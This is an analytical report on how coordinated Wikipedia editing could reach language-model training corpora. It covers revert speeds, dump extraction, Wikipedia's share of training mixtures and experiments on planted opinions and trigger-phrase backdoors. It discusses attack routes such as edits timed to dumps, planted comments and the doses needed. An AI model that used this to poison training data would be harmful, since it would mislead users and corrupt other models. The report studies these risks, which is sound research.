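# Protecting Wikipedia-derived training text from coordinated editing

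## How Wikipedia is edited and how its text reaches training corpora

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. It has editions in more than 300 languages, and the nonprofit that hosts it, the Wikimedia Foundation, gives the full text away for reuse. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use this text for training. Such a model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a large body of text called a training corpus, and nearly every corpus with published contents includes Wikipedia. A person who edits an article may therefore change what a later model learns about the subject, and a coordinated group could do this deliberately.

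How far a group of coordinated editors would get depends on how Wikipedia is edited and how its text reaches training corpora. Following one sentence through this process is the easiest way to see how it works. French Wikipedia's article on nationalism describes it as a political principle that appeared at the end of the eighteenth century and tends to legitimise a nation-state for each people. A footnote cites the scholars Ernest Gellner and Eric Hobsbawm. The sentence is a useful example because *WPTokens* (Joubert, 2026) analysed it piece by piece while building a dataset of changes to French Wikipedia.

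### Saving, checking and reverting

An editor changes a sentence in a Wikipedia article by pressing "edit", altering the text in a box and saving. On most articles in the English and French editions, the change goes live immediately, without anyone's approval. The site stores the result as a new revision, which is a complete version of the article, and keeps the earlier revisions with their dates and authors.

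Volunteers check edits after they are published. Registered editors can keep a watchlist, which shows recent changes to the articles they choose to follow. Other volunteers review new edits across the whole site, using software that lists suspicious ones first, and bots undo some of the crudest damage before a person sees it. Articles that nobody watches get much less checking than famous ones.

Anyone who objects to an edit can revert it, which restores the earlier text. Joubert counted how often this happens over the full history of French Wikipedia up to April 2026, which covers 2.75 million articles and 153.6 million revisions, or about 56 per article. The method treats a revision as a revert if its text is identical to one of the 15 versions before it, and counts everything in between as reverted. By that measure, other editors or the authors themselves undid 5.3% of all revisions. The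 true share of contested edits must be higher, since the method misses cases where an editor deletes one bad sentence and keeps the rest of an edit. Excluding the reverted edits, about 61% of the sentences ever added were still there in April 2026, in the same or similar wording.

Reverts tend to come quickly when they come at all, but many take longer than a few minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), an early study of how an attacker might exploit the dumps, found that roughly 35% of reverts on English Wikipedia took more than half an hour. It covers edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and assumes that each revert undid the edit just before it, which can only make the delays look shorter. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) followed newcomers' edits over 14-day windows. When another editor undid a newcomer's work within 48 hours, the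 median wait was 105 minutes. Newcomers who undid their own edits took a median of one minute, so combining the two groups would make other editors look faster than they were. The 105-minute median also excludes edits reverted after 48 hours.

### Who can do what

People without an account can edit most articles, and in the French data they made 15.4% of all revisions. English Wikipedia published their IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, until November 2025. It now shows a generated name such as "~2025-01234-78" instead. *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) reported the switch in the *Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run.

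Registering an account takes a minute and requires no proof of identity. On English Wikipedia, an account that is four days old and has made ten edits can create articles and edit lightly protected pages. Editing pages on the most disputed subjects often requires an account that is 30 days old and has made 500 edits. These thresholds stop people acting out of boredom or impulse, but they would barely hinder a patient group.

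English Wikipedia has roughly 800 administrators, who are experienced editors approved for the job by other editors. They can delete pages, block accounts and protect an article so that only some editors may change it. They get no extra say over what an article should contain. A much smaller group, the checkusers, can look up the IP addresses behind accounts to see whether one person is running several.

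The Arbitration Committee, a panel of about 15 editors elected by the English Wikipedia community, ranks above them. Its rulings bind everyone, but they cover only conduct, such as whether an editor behaved badly or should be barred from editing a subject. The committee does not decide whether an article's content is correct. Many other language editions have no such body.

The Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers and sets the terms of use but mostly stays out of editorial decisions. It can override a community in serious cases. In September 2021, after investigating a group of editors on Chinese Wikipedia, it banned seven people from all its sites, and twelve others lost their administrator rights.

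### The rules that an edit must meet

Wikipedia's central content rule, the neutral point of view, requires articles to represent the views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion to their weight in those sources. Giving every side equal space, such as devoting half the article on the Earth to the view that it is flat, would break this rule. Judging proportion properly takes some knowledge of the whole literature on a subject, which a volunteer checking a single edit probably doesn't have. When a passage with a decent source looks slanted, editors usually reword it or add the other side, because bias alone is not normally a reason to delete it.

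Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden of proof on whoever adds or restores material. Quotations, and any claim that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, need an inline citation (a footnote next to the text) to a reliable source that directly supports them. Other editors may remove a claim that lacks a required citation. A reliable source is, roughly, a published one with a reputation for checking facts, though it may have its own point of view.

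Editors settle disagreements by consensus on the talk page, a discussion page attached to each article. They are supposed to judge arguments by Wikipedia's rules instead of counting votes, but it is still hard for one person to resist five who agree. Two rules exist largely for that reason. One bars sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that a person uses deceptively, for instance to fake a second opinion. The other bars canvassing, which is recruiting people to a discussion because of the side they will take. Editors may still post a neutral notice of the discussion.

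Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, editors have a financial conflict of interest on any topic to which they are connected as, for example, an owner, employee, contractor or investor. Paid editors must disclose who is paying them and on whose behalf they edit. Strong opinions about a subject do not alone count as a financial conflict.

### From the dump to plain text

If the new wording about nationalism survives all this, it is copied into the next dump, the bulk copy of all articles that Wikimedia publishes. The foundation released dumps twice a month until January 2026, when it switched to once a month, as described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on its public task tracker. It also retired some older file formats but kept the "pages-articles" file, which is a standard starting point for a training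 corpus. This file contains only the current revision of each article. The full revision history is a separate and far larger download.

A Wikipedia dump contains each page's text as it was when the export reached that page, so an attacker might try to time an edit to the dump. Even if an editor reverts the change on Wikipedia an hour later, it stays in that dump.

Wikipedia text also reaches training corpora inside larger collections such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit's running archive of the web. Clayoquot and Bayer (2025), in *Wikipedia's political bias; "Ethical" LLMs accede to copyright owners' demands*, suggest that this route is perhaps more common than dumps. A corpus builder who uses Common Crawl gets each Wikipedia page as it stood when the crawler captured it.

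Either way, someone has to convert the pages to plain text. Articles in the standard dumps are in wikitext, a markup language, and extraction removes most of the markup. NVIDIA offers a free tool for this called Curator. According to its documentation page, *Wikipedia*, the tool finds the web addresses of the latest dump, downloads the compressed files, splits them into individual articles and cleans the markup out of each one. (The page still describes the dumps as twice-monthly.) Each resulting record contains the article's text, title, identifying number, web address and language, plus the name of the source file. It has no fields for the revision number or for the author and date of the last edit.

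The cleaning step matters more than it sounds. Škorić and Palma (2026), in *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora*, describe theirs in detail, for seven South Slavic languages:

- They keep only pages from the article section of the site, which leaves out talk pages, and drop redirects and anything under 80 characters.
- They move category labels into a separate list and delete hidden comments, where editors sometimes leave each other warnings.
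- They discard templates, the reusable snippets that produce everything from information boxes to maintenance tags, apart from a short list of exceptions such as poems and block quotations.
- They reduce links to their visible words and tables to their contents.
- They delete every footnote along with what it contains, and then whole sections with headings such as "References" and "External links".

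Joubert splits the specimen sentence into one sentence of prose and eight pieces of markup: four links, three templates and the footnote. A template supplies the words for "eighteenth century", so removing the templates leaves French prose that reads, in translation, "appeared at the end of the , tending to legitimise". Joubert's software, which is for sociologists, stores the removed template separately. A pipeline that follows Škorić and Palma's rules would leave the same gap and also lose the mentions of Gellner and Hobsbawm.

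The loss of footnotes and tags is more serious than a missing century, because Wikipedia's readers use them to judge claims. On the site, a sentence with three good citations looks different from one with a "citation needed" tag. This sort of cleaning removes the citations and also the tag, which is a template, so the two sentences end up looking equally sound.

Some builders take more care. Hugging Face's *FineWiki*, which covers 325 language editions, starts from copies of the finished web pages, where the site has already filled in the templates, so the century would survive. It also records each page's revision number and the date of its last change. But it drops reference sections, as well as the message boxes where editors post notices such as a warning that an article's neutrality is in dispute. Clayoquot and Bayer point out that *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly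 licensed text, includes talk pages. This is unusual, and it means the collection contains the arguments over an article along with the article.

Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* says that most corpus builders convert Wikipedia dumps to plain text and so lose the editor, the revision date, the licence and the references. Wikimedia Enterprise is the foundation's commercial arm and is promoting a richer product, but the published pipelines support its criticism. The discarded information still exists, and some datasets now include parts of it, but most of the text that models have learned from came without it.

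After extraction, the builder mixes the articles with web pages, books and code, then trains the model on the mixture. Training may repeat the Wikipedia portion several times.

### Three different threats

People who worry about manipulated training text often lump together problems that have little in common apart from the edit button.

**Crude damage** includes insults, nonsense and false dates of death. It plainly breaks the rules, so anyone who sees it can revert it without a discussion. A single crude edit is also unlikely to reach a model. If it lasts 105 minutes, the median in the newcomer study, and starts at a random moment, it has about one chance in 400 of being there when a monthly dump copies the page. Some damage gets through anyway because there is so much of it, but most of that will be scattered junk that pushes a model in no particular direction, unless someone times the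 edits to be live when the page is copied.

**Deceptive accounts** are harder to detect because the text may look reasonable while the editor lies about who they are. One person may pose as four, or a company's contractor may pose as a hobbyist. Such accounts may work for weeks before anyone connects them, and their edits can remain after the accounts are blocked if other editors have built on the text. But the deception is a matter of fact, so once a checkuser or an attentive editor has shown that four accounts belong to one person, administrators can block them without judging the quality of the edits.

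**Policy-compliant edits** are sourced, civil and within the rules, whatever their motive. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek and Gnauck, 2026) describes a recent example. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, an advocacy group to which Gnauck belongs, add sourced material on animal welfare to relevant articles. They have made 125 edits across 115 pages, and the paper reports that these edits measurably influenced how language models handle the subject.

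Edits like these can last for years, although the best evidence for that is indirect. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted scientific papers on English Wikipedia. About 72% needed repair because an editor had added them before the retraction, or after it without a warning. These citations persisted for a median of 3.68 years, long enough to enter about 44 consecutive monthly dumps, even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone, retractions are public, and a bot exists to flag the affected citations. A slanted but accurate paragraph has no similar public notice or bot to flag it. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if an editor had removed it or put a warning in the article's main text, so a bot's flag in the reference list did not count. That test may be strict on Wikipedia's editors,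 but it is the right one for training text because extraction usually deletes the reference list.

It is less clear whether the animal welfare campaign should be called an attack. If all 125 edits are accurate and each volunteer uses a single account, a patroller who opens any of the 115 pages finds a relevant fact with a proper citation, as the verifiability policy requires. The volunteers have no employer to disclose. Wikipedia forbids using articles as a soapbox, but an editor who invokes that rule has to point to something wrong with the text. Coordination alone doesn't make the campaign an attack either. Libraries and universities hold edit-a-thons, where groups spend an afternoon adding articles on topics such as women in science, and Wikipedians generally welcome these events.

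If these edits are a problem, it is because of their combined effect. A paragraph here and there across 115 articles could give a subject more room in Wikipedia than it has in the published literature, and the neutrality rule requires coverage to be proportionate. But editors apply that rule one article at a time, and no one is responsible for reading all 115 together. Anyone who did would need to know how much attention animal welfare deserves in an article about, for example, a food company, which is what the advocates and their critics disagree about. The advocates may also be right that Wikipedia had neglected the subject, in which case their edits corrected the gap, and a model trained on the result is better informed than it would have been. A corpus builder who wants to screen out campaigns like this one must either take a side on animal welfare or find a test that works without knowing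 which cause a campaign promotes.

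## How much weight Wikipedia carries in training mixtures

Developers of the best-known language models of 2020 to 2023 heavily upweighted Wikipedia, meaning they gave it a larger share of training than its size alone would give it, usually by repeating it. A sentence in a Wikipedia article therefore counted for more than the same sentence on an ordinary web page. People often describe this as general practice, but among recent models with published recipes, it is true only of some stages of training.

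Wikipedia's share of a training mixture is different from the number of passes it gets. The share is the percentage of training tokens (words or pieces of words) that come from Wikipedia. The number of passes is how many times training goes through the whole of Wikipedia. A small source can get four passes and still make up a very small share of the total.

### From GPT-3 to Dolma

The common claim that training mixtures give Wikipedia more weight than its size probably goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens OpenAI had collected, or 0.6%. OpenAI gave it 3% of the training mixture, so the model was trained on the Wikipedia text 3.4 times over. Training covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

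The Pile, a corpus that the research group EleutherAI released the same year, included three passes over English Wikipedia, which made up 1.5% of the training mixture. Meta's first LLaMA model (2023) was trained on about two and a half passes over Wikipedia, which made up 4.5% of its mixture. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used two passes over Wikipedia in version 1.7 of its Dolma corpus in 2024.

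Wikipedia's share has since fallen a long way in the open recipes, partly because training runs grew much faster than Wikipedia did. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, while Olmo 3, a 2025 model from Ai2, trained on up to 5.93 trillion. Ai2's copy of English Wikipedia, bundled with the textbook site Wikibooks, has only 3.69 billion tokens, so making it 3% of that run would take 48 passes over the text.

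Few builders would do that, because repetition stops helping after a few passes. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Ai2 developed to set Olmo 3's mixture, which includes a hard limit on repeats. If a source holds N tokens, the run lasts R tokens and the builder allows at most k passes, the source's share cannot exceed kN/R. With a limit of four passes, Ai2's Wikipedia text could fill at most 1.5% of a one-trillion-token run and 0.25% of Olmo 3's run.

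### What the recent open recipes do

Ai2 publishes its training data along with its models, so anyone can check its mixtures. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how OLMo 2 was trained in two stages. The main stage uses at least 90% of the computation, and its data is mostly web pages. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 3.7 billion of its 3.90 trillion tokens, just under 0.1%.

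The developers then run mid-training, a short late stage on selected high-quality text, to add knowledge and repair weaknesses. The share of Wikipedia and Wikibooks jumps at this stage, to 7.11% of a mix of 50 billion tokens, 3.57% of a mix of 100 billion and 4.86% of a mix of 300 billion. The two smaller mixes include this text once. The largest repeats it four times because the team wanted to keep the proportions between sources roughly steady as the mix grew.

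OLMo 2 gives Wikipedia much more weight in mid-training than in the main stage. In the smallest mid-training mix, one token in 14 comes from Wikipedia or Wikibooks, against about one in 1,050 in the main stage. Walsh and colleagues compared several candidate mixes, but these changed many sources at once, so the scores don't show whether the extra Wikipedia text helped.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did not upweight Wikipedia. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 2.51 billion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the main stage, or 0.04%, which is about two thirds of one pass through the two sources. They make up almost exactly the same share of the 9.31 trillion tokens that Ai2 had to choose from. Ai2 did upweight other material, giving programming code about three passes and a set of mathematical web pages more than four.

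The limit on repeats doesn't explain Wikipedia's 0.04% share, because four passes would allow 0.25%. Ai2 chose the mixture by training many tiny models on different mixes and predicting which mix would score best on a set of tests. The winning mix left Wikipedia's share roughly unchanged. I would not read that as proof that extra Wikipedia is useless, since the method in *Olmix* also penalises mixes that stray from the sources' natural proportions. Ettinger and colleagues add that small, valuable sources may have little effect in the main stage and are better kept for mid-training.

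Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains no plain Wikipedia articles, but 3 billion of its 100 billion tokens (3%) are reading-comprehension questions and answers that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model wrote from Wikipedia passages. Olmo 3 trains on more Wikipedia-derived text in this short late stage than on Wikipedia itself in the main stage.

Apertus, a Swiss model that covers more than 1,800 languages, was also trained on Wikipedia late in the run. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, list it only in the last of five pretraining stages, which runs from 13.5 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. The sources for that stage hold 2.98 trillion tokens, including 33 billion (1.1%) from a multilingual Wikipedia corpus. The stage is only long enough to use about half of the tokens in its sources. If training sampled them evenly, it used about half of the Wikipedia text, which would be 0.1% of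 the whole run.

None of these figures describe the models that most people use. The leading closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish their mixtures, so each could be following OLMo 2's pattern, Olmo 3's or neither. Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain that many companies that let people download their models also disclose hardly anything about their training data beyond the number of tokens.

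### Counting one paragraph

Suppose an editor added a paragraph to an English article in January 2023, and it was still there in March, the date of the copy Ai2 uses. How many times would each model have been trained on it?

Wikipedia's weight in OLMo 2's training depends on the model's size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ai2 trained the larger versions for longer. It also finished each version by averaging the parameters from several mid-training runs that started from the same point. The counts below follow from the published token totals, and the fractions are averages over all paragraphs.

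| Model | Main stage | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1 | 1 in each of three runs |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 1.3 | 1 in each of three runs, 4 in a fourth |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 1.6 | 1 in each of three runs, 4 in a fourth |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.7 | None directly |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.6 | None directly |

The smallest OLMo 2 is an average of three runs, each trained on the paragraph twice in all. Averaging the runs does not add these exposures together, so two is the fairest count for the finished model. For the 13-billion-parameter version, one run was trained on the paragraph about five times and the other three a little over twice each.

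In Olmo 3's training, a given Wikipedia paragraph has roughly a two-in-three chance of appearing in the main stage. It may also appear in mid-training as the basis for a question and answer, if Qwen2.5 generated one about a fact it contains.

Wikipedia appears only twice among the 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2, but the second pass comes at a point where developers expect text to have more effect. Walsh and colleagues tested this by giving a model that had finished the main stage a short extra run in which about 200 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the text, were mathematical. Its score on a sample of school maths problems rose from 28.5% to 61%. The run used a large block of practice material aimed at one skill, so the result doesn't show what a single paragraph would do. It does suggest that counting passes without considering when they happen would understate Wikipedia's weight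 in OLMo 2.

### Routes that the direct share misses

Many websites republish Wikipedia's articles. Web crawls collect these copies, which are then counted as web pages. Common Crawl supplies 76% of Olmo 3's main mixture, so even a small proportion of Wikipedia text in it could exceed the 0.04% of the mixture that comes directly from Wikipedia.

Removing duplicates should remove most mirrors. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and deleted exact copies, then near-copies, such as pages that differ only in their headers and footers, keeping the most recently crawled version. But they searched for near-copies only within each of 32 portions of the data, so two slightly different mirrors of an article could both survive if they fell into different portions.

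A surviving mirror could make up more of the training data than the original. Within each topic, Ai2 discarded the web pages its quality filter rated in the bottom 40% and repeated the best ones up to seven times. If one full copy of its Wikipedia text survived among the web pages and all of it got seven passes, it would make up 0.44% of training, about ten times the direct share. The real figure is probably much lower, because Ai2 trained the filter to favour text that resembles chatbot conversations and explanations from Reddit, and an encyclopedia article may not rate especially well. The training data are public, so somebody could count the mirrors.

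Wikipedia text also reaches training data after other models rewrite it, and this second route is harder to trace. Besides the questions in Olmo 3's mid-training, the data that taught Apertus to follow instructions includes about 884,000 questions and answers based on Wikipedia, more than a fifth of the examples. Once a model has turned an article into a question and answer, the wording may no longer match the original. A builder who later learns that a sentence was planted may therefore miss the rewritten version when searching the corpus for it.

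Developers have also used Wikipedia to choose which web pages to include in training mixtures. OpenAI trained GPT-3's web filter to select pages that resembled a reference collection, which included Wikipedia. Meta's filter for LLaMA selected pages that resembled the ones Wikipedia articles cite. Some developers still use Wikipedia in this way. FineWeb-2, the main multilingual source for Apertus, has a filter based on each language's most common words, which its developers identified from Wikipedia. A filter like this draws on a great many articles, so a campaign of 125 edits, like the one Brazilek and Gnauck describe, would hardly affect it.

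Reliance on Wikipedia is often heavier outside English. LLaMA is an extreme case because Meta kept only English pages from its web crawls but included Wikipedia in 20 languages. For most of the other 19, Wikipedia was the main source of training text. Apertus has far more web text in languages other than English, which make up about 40% of its pretraining data. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the amount of text per language falls quickly, and they applied no quality or toxicity filter beyond the 20 languages with the most text. Wikipedia can therefore be 0.1% of a training mixture overall but a much larger share of the text in a language with few websites, where fewer people may also be checking the Wikipedia edition.

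### How old the copy is

Model developers often reuse old copies of Wikipedia. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, was trained on web pages from as late as December 2024, but its direct copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. The download page for its source data, Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, directs users to Dolma v1.7 for the Wikipedia portion. OLMo 2 also took its Wikipedia text from Dolma v1.7, so an error in that copy could have reached both generations of models, even if Wikipedia editors fixed it in April 2023.

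The old copy also excludes later edits, so an edit from 2024 cannot reach Olmo 3 through it, however long the edit lasts on Wikipedia. The edit could still reach the model through a Wikipedia mirror that Common Crawl captured that year.

Newer copies are available, such as FineWiki, the Hugging Face dataset that keeps revision numbers, which uses dumps from August 2025. A builder who replaced Dolma's copy with FineWiki would get 29 months of corrections, but also the edits of any coordinated campaign active during that time.

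This makes timing an edit to a particular dump unreliable. The attacker doesn't know which month's dump a builder will pick, and most dumps may never be used to train a major model. If a builder does use the targeted dump, the text could stay in use for years. An edit that survives on Wikipedia will be in whichever later dump the builder chooses, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the right one.

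## What experiments show about edits changing models

A model can train on a sentence several times and still give the same answers it would have given without it. Only an experiment can show whether a sentence changes a model's answers, and most researchers who have run one used invented text. Only Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck have tried to measure the influence of a real Wikipedia campaign, the 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. Their results are real but support a much weaker claim than their conclusion, which is that a small group of volunteers can shape how language models handle a subject.

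### Three ways of measuring influence

During training, each document pushes a model's parameters in a particular direction, called a gradient. The first method, TrackStar, calculates the gradients for a document and a question, then scores how closely they align. A high score suggests that training on the document would help the model answer the question.

Brazilek and colleagues took 36 sections that the campaign wrote and paired each with another section of the same article, such as a company's history or store locations. They ran TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 control questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has. If subject matter made no difference, the campaign's sections would take half of the top five places. Their actual share was 68% for the welfare questions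 and 51.7% for the control questions.

The second method, MAGIC, estimates what would change if one document were removed from training. It fine-tunes a model, which means training an already trained model a little further on a small set of texts. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate how much each text raised or lowered the model's prediction error on a question. Brazilek and colleagues used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and 236 texts, half of them passages from the campaign and half random chunks of unrelated Wikipedia articles. They repeated the run with five different shuffles of the texts. The ten most influential texts for welfare questions came from the campaign every time. For control questions, four to six of the top ten did, which is about what chance would give.

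MAGIC also ranks individual edits. The most influential ones tended to contain specific commitments, names and dates. A passage about a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages and a charity's complaint about slow progress ranked in the top ten in four of the five runs. Scorecard ratings and short statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the edits that most influence a model are also the ones Wikipedia patrollers have the least reason to remove.

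For the third method, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the campaign's passages and another on the unrelated chunks. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On animal welfare text, the model scored 11.9 before fine-tuning, 8.4 after fine-tuning on the campaign's passages, and 12.4 after fine-tuning on the unrelated chunks.

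### What the comparison leaves out

All three methods compare text about animal welfare with text about something else. A passage on cage-free eggs should help a model answer a question about cage-free eggs more than a list of store locations does. Showing that this campaign's edits matter would require comparing them with animal welfare text from other writers, which Brazilek and colleagues leave to future work.

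The drop in perplexity from 11.9 to 8.4 probably also overstates what the model learned about the subject. The paper's abstract describes the welfare text as "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it. But the methods section describes fine-tuning each model on one set of passages and then measuring how well both models predict those same two sets. It mentions no separate test set. A model that has just trained on a passage will predict it better, partly by memorising it.

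Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods tested what a chatbot would say. Their sample queries are questions and search phrases, and they describe no accompanying answers. MAGIC may therefore have measured how well the model predicts the wording of a question about animal welfare rather than how it would answer one.

The effect was less confined to animal welfare than the paper suggests. The campaign's passages had a statistically significant average influence on the control questions in four of the five runs, though it was 6 to 30 times smaller than on the welfare questions.

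The campaign, to which Gnauck belongs, supplied its own editing records, and the authors all disclose ties to animal welfare research organisations. A replication by someone with no stake in the result would therefore be useful, though the five runs agree closely enough that these ties are no reason to doubt the numbers.

### The dilution argument

The study does not show that the edits were in either Llama model's original training data. Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless argue that the largest commercial models have already been trained on the edits, with an effect only two to five times weaker than the one they measured.

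Their calculation assumes that a document's influence is inversely proportional to the size of the corpus. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, compared with the 1 trillion they assume for their small model, therefore gives a 15-fold dilution. They also assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its natural weight and make three passes over it, which together increase its influence ninefold. Dividing 15 by 9 gives about 1.7, which they round up to a range of two to five.

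Upweighting a source usually means repeating it, so multiplying the weight by the number of passes counts the repetition twice. Dividing by three alone gives a fivefold dilution, at the top of their range. With Olmo 3's two thirds of a pass over Wikipedia, the same calculation gives about 22-fold.

Brazilek and colleagues measured their effects after fine-tuning on 236 texts, half of them from the campaign, rather than after pretraining. They don't give the length of the passages, but at 200 tokens each, the 118 campaign texts would total about 24,000 tokens, or one token in 250 million in a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's. Going from half of the texts to that share is a far larger dilution than 5-fold or 22-fold, and nobody knows how much of the effect would remain.

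They also argue that news reports and charities' press releases repeat the same facts, which would reinforce the edits. That may well be true, but if the rest of the web already links a supermarket to a broken promise about eggs, a model would probably learn the link without Wikipedia, and less of the effect would be due to the edits.

### Planting opinions during pretraining

Better evidence on dilution comes from training models from scratch on a corpus that includes planted text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had written to plant false or one-sided beliefs. The planted text consisted of short conversations covering 100 comparisons. Half favoured one product over a rival, and half gave the wrong answer to a factual question, such as which of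 two mountains is taller.

Zhang and colleagues then put the models through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and tested them on questions they had kept back. The planted beliefs persisted. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered no and made up an area for each state. To measure the overall effect, they counted how often a model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite. They report the increases only in a chart whose axis stops at 25 percentage points. They tested smaller doses only for a different attack, which made models produce gibberish.

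Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested smaller amounts of planted opinion text. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Olmo 3's corpus, adding short texts in the style of website comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pretraining, they instruction-tuned each model by training it on example conversations that contained no planted text. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the smallest and largest models assigned a higher probability to the favoured brand.

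| Planted share of training | 65M, before tuning | 65M, after | 1.3B, before tuning | 1.3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the highest dose, about 40% of the shift remained after instruction tuning in the smallest model, and under 15% in the two largest. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, two or three points remained at every dose. With only 20 test prompts per pair of brands, I hesitate to call that more than noise.

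The format of the planted text also mattered. The figures in the table come from comments laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which no Wikipedia article resembles. Graf and colleagues also tested the same material without speaker labels, which is closer to encyclopedia prose but still a question followed by an answer. At the highest dose, the unlabeled text moved the largest model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning and by −0.3 points after it.

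These results fit poorly with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted beliefs persisted in models up to five times larger and saw no clear trend with size. Both groups used conversation-style text, but their later training differed, and either study's method could be unusual. Developers of commercial models do far more of this later training than either group did. It is unclear whether that would remove a slant more thoroughly, or remove only the kinds of slant that the example conversations happen to cover.

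Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training, but this is a poorer defence. Graf and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini documents containing planted text and had it rephrase them in the style of Wikipedia. The planted opinion survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with 1.2% for gibberish.

### How much text an attacker would need

Zhang and colleagues used a dose of 0.1%. In a 6-trillion-token mixture, that would be 6 billion tokens, more than twice the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in Olmo 3's main stage. Even an attacker who rewrote every article in English Wikipedia would not reach that dose.

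Zhang and colleagues considered it practical for an attacker to alter 0.1% of a model's training data. An earlier study had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a dump, and Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data for the first OLMo model. Together, these figures imply that an attacker could alter roughly 0.27% of the whole corpus. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's data, so the same attack would reach about 0.003%, a hundred times less. That is still within the range of doses that affected Graf and colleagues' models before instruction tuning. But the attack would require crude, well-timed damage to one word in every 15 of the encyclopedia, and no campaign of sourced, civil edits could come close to that amount.

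Mid-training could change this calculation. In OLMo 2's smallest mid-training mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 7.11% of the tokens, so altering 6.5% of that text would affect nearly 0.5% of the mix. Both groups spread their planted text throughout pretraining, so neither tested the effect of concentrating it near the end.

An attacker who mainly wants volume may do better elsewhere. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page would end up in a training corpus:

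- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments.
- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of those pages.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the language and quality filters used for Olmo 3.

Multiplied together, these come to 0.13% of pages, while Wikipedia articles are only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. This comparison overstates the comments' relative weight, because it assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl and counts a page with a 40-word comment as equal to a whole article. Graf and colleagues also posted no comments on live sites, where spam filters would presumably have stopped some of them. Even so, a developer who secured Wikipedia perfectly would still be exposed to text planted in comments on other sites.

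### Why 250 documents is a different kind of result

Discussions of planted text often cite a much smaller number, 250 documents, which comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the trigger made the models produce gibberish. One hundred planted documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

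Experiments with trigger phrases don't show that 250 Wikipedia edits could change what any model says about any subject. A trigger phrase is chosen because it appears almost nowhere else, so nothing in the other 260 billion tokens contradicts the planted documents. A slanted account of Boeing, however, has to compete with everything else the corpus contains about Boeing, and a larger corpus contains more of it. Later training is also unlikely to include the trigger, but it may well include questions about companies or animals.

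Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and 2,500 documents produced it in only 1.4% of tests. But their backdoors survived later training better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found the opposite for opinions.

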